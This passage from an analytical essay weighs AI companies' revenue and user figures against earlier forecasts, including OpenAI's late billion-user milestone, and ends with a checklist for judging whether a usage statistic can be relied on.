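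Revenue is the more reliable of those two, because a company can't raise it by counting one customer twice. But *annualised* revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a burst of wasteful use counts as if it would last all year. Even if a tenth of the July revenue had come from tokens that customers later stopped buying, the remaining $90 billion would still have matched the superforecasters' number five months early. Todd also compares Anthropic's roughly $65 billion in September with the $38 billion that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave for the largest AI company. Anthropic's revenue would have to be more than 40% lower to close that gap.

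Revenue didn't beat everyone's forecast. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

Todd's comparison of levels is accurate, but it is poor evidence that adoption at work sped up more than people expected. Forecasters who expected 4% had seen a starting level of 2%, so they expected the share to double. If 4.1% is the right level for late 2024 and comes from the same series as the 5.7%, the share grew by about 39% in a year. In that case, the forecasts were too low because of the low starting level, even though forecasters overestimated growth.

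OpenAI's user count is easier to inflate than any of these targets, yet it grew more slowly than planned. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was only about to do so at the end of July 2026. The missed target is modest evidence that OpenAI didn't loosen its definition of a user to meet its goals, since the end of 2025 was the obvious time to do so.

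Existing customers handing more work to agents could also explain the slow user growth and fast revenue growth, because the agents' tokens add to revenue without adding users. A forecaster who watched only the user count in that period would have thought AI was behind schedule.

### A checklist for a usage figure

1. Decide whether the question is about people, delegated work, load or spending. Reject the figure for that purpose if it measures something else and no reliable ratio connects the two.
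2. Look for the unit, the period and the products covered. If any is missing, use the figure only as an order of magnitude.
3. Leave automated activity in when measuring work or load. Take it out when counting people.
4. If the automated share comes from a detector, correct it using the lowest and highest sensitivity that recent tests support.
5. If the figure counts accounts, calculate bounds from the automated share and the number of accounts per person.
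6. For growth, check whether the publisher changed its method between the two dates. Then repeat the calculation with a higher automated share at the later one.
7. Accept the figure if the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. If it wouldn't, find a survey or payment record before relying on it.
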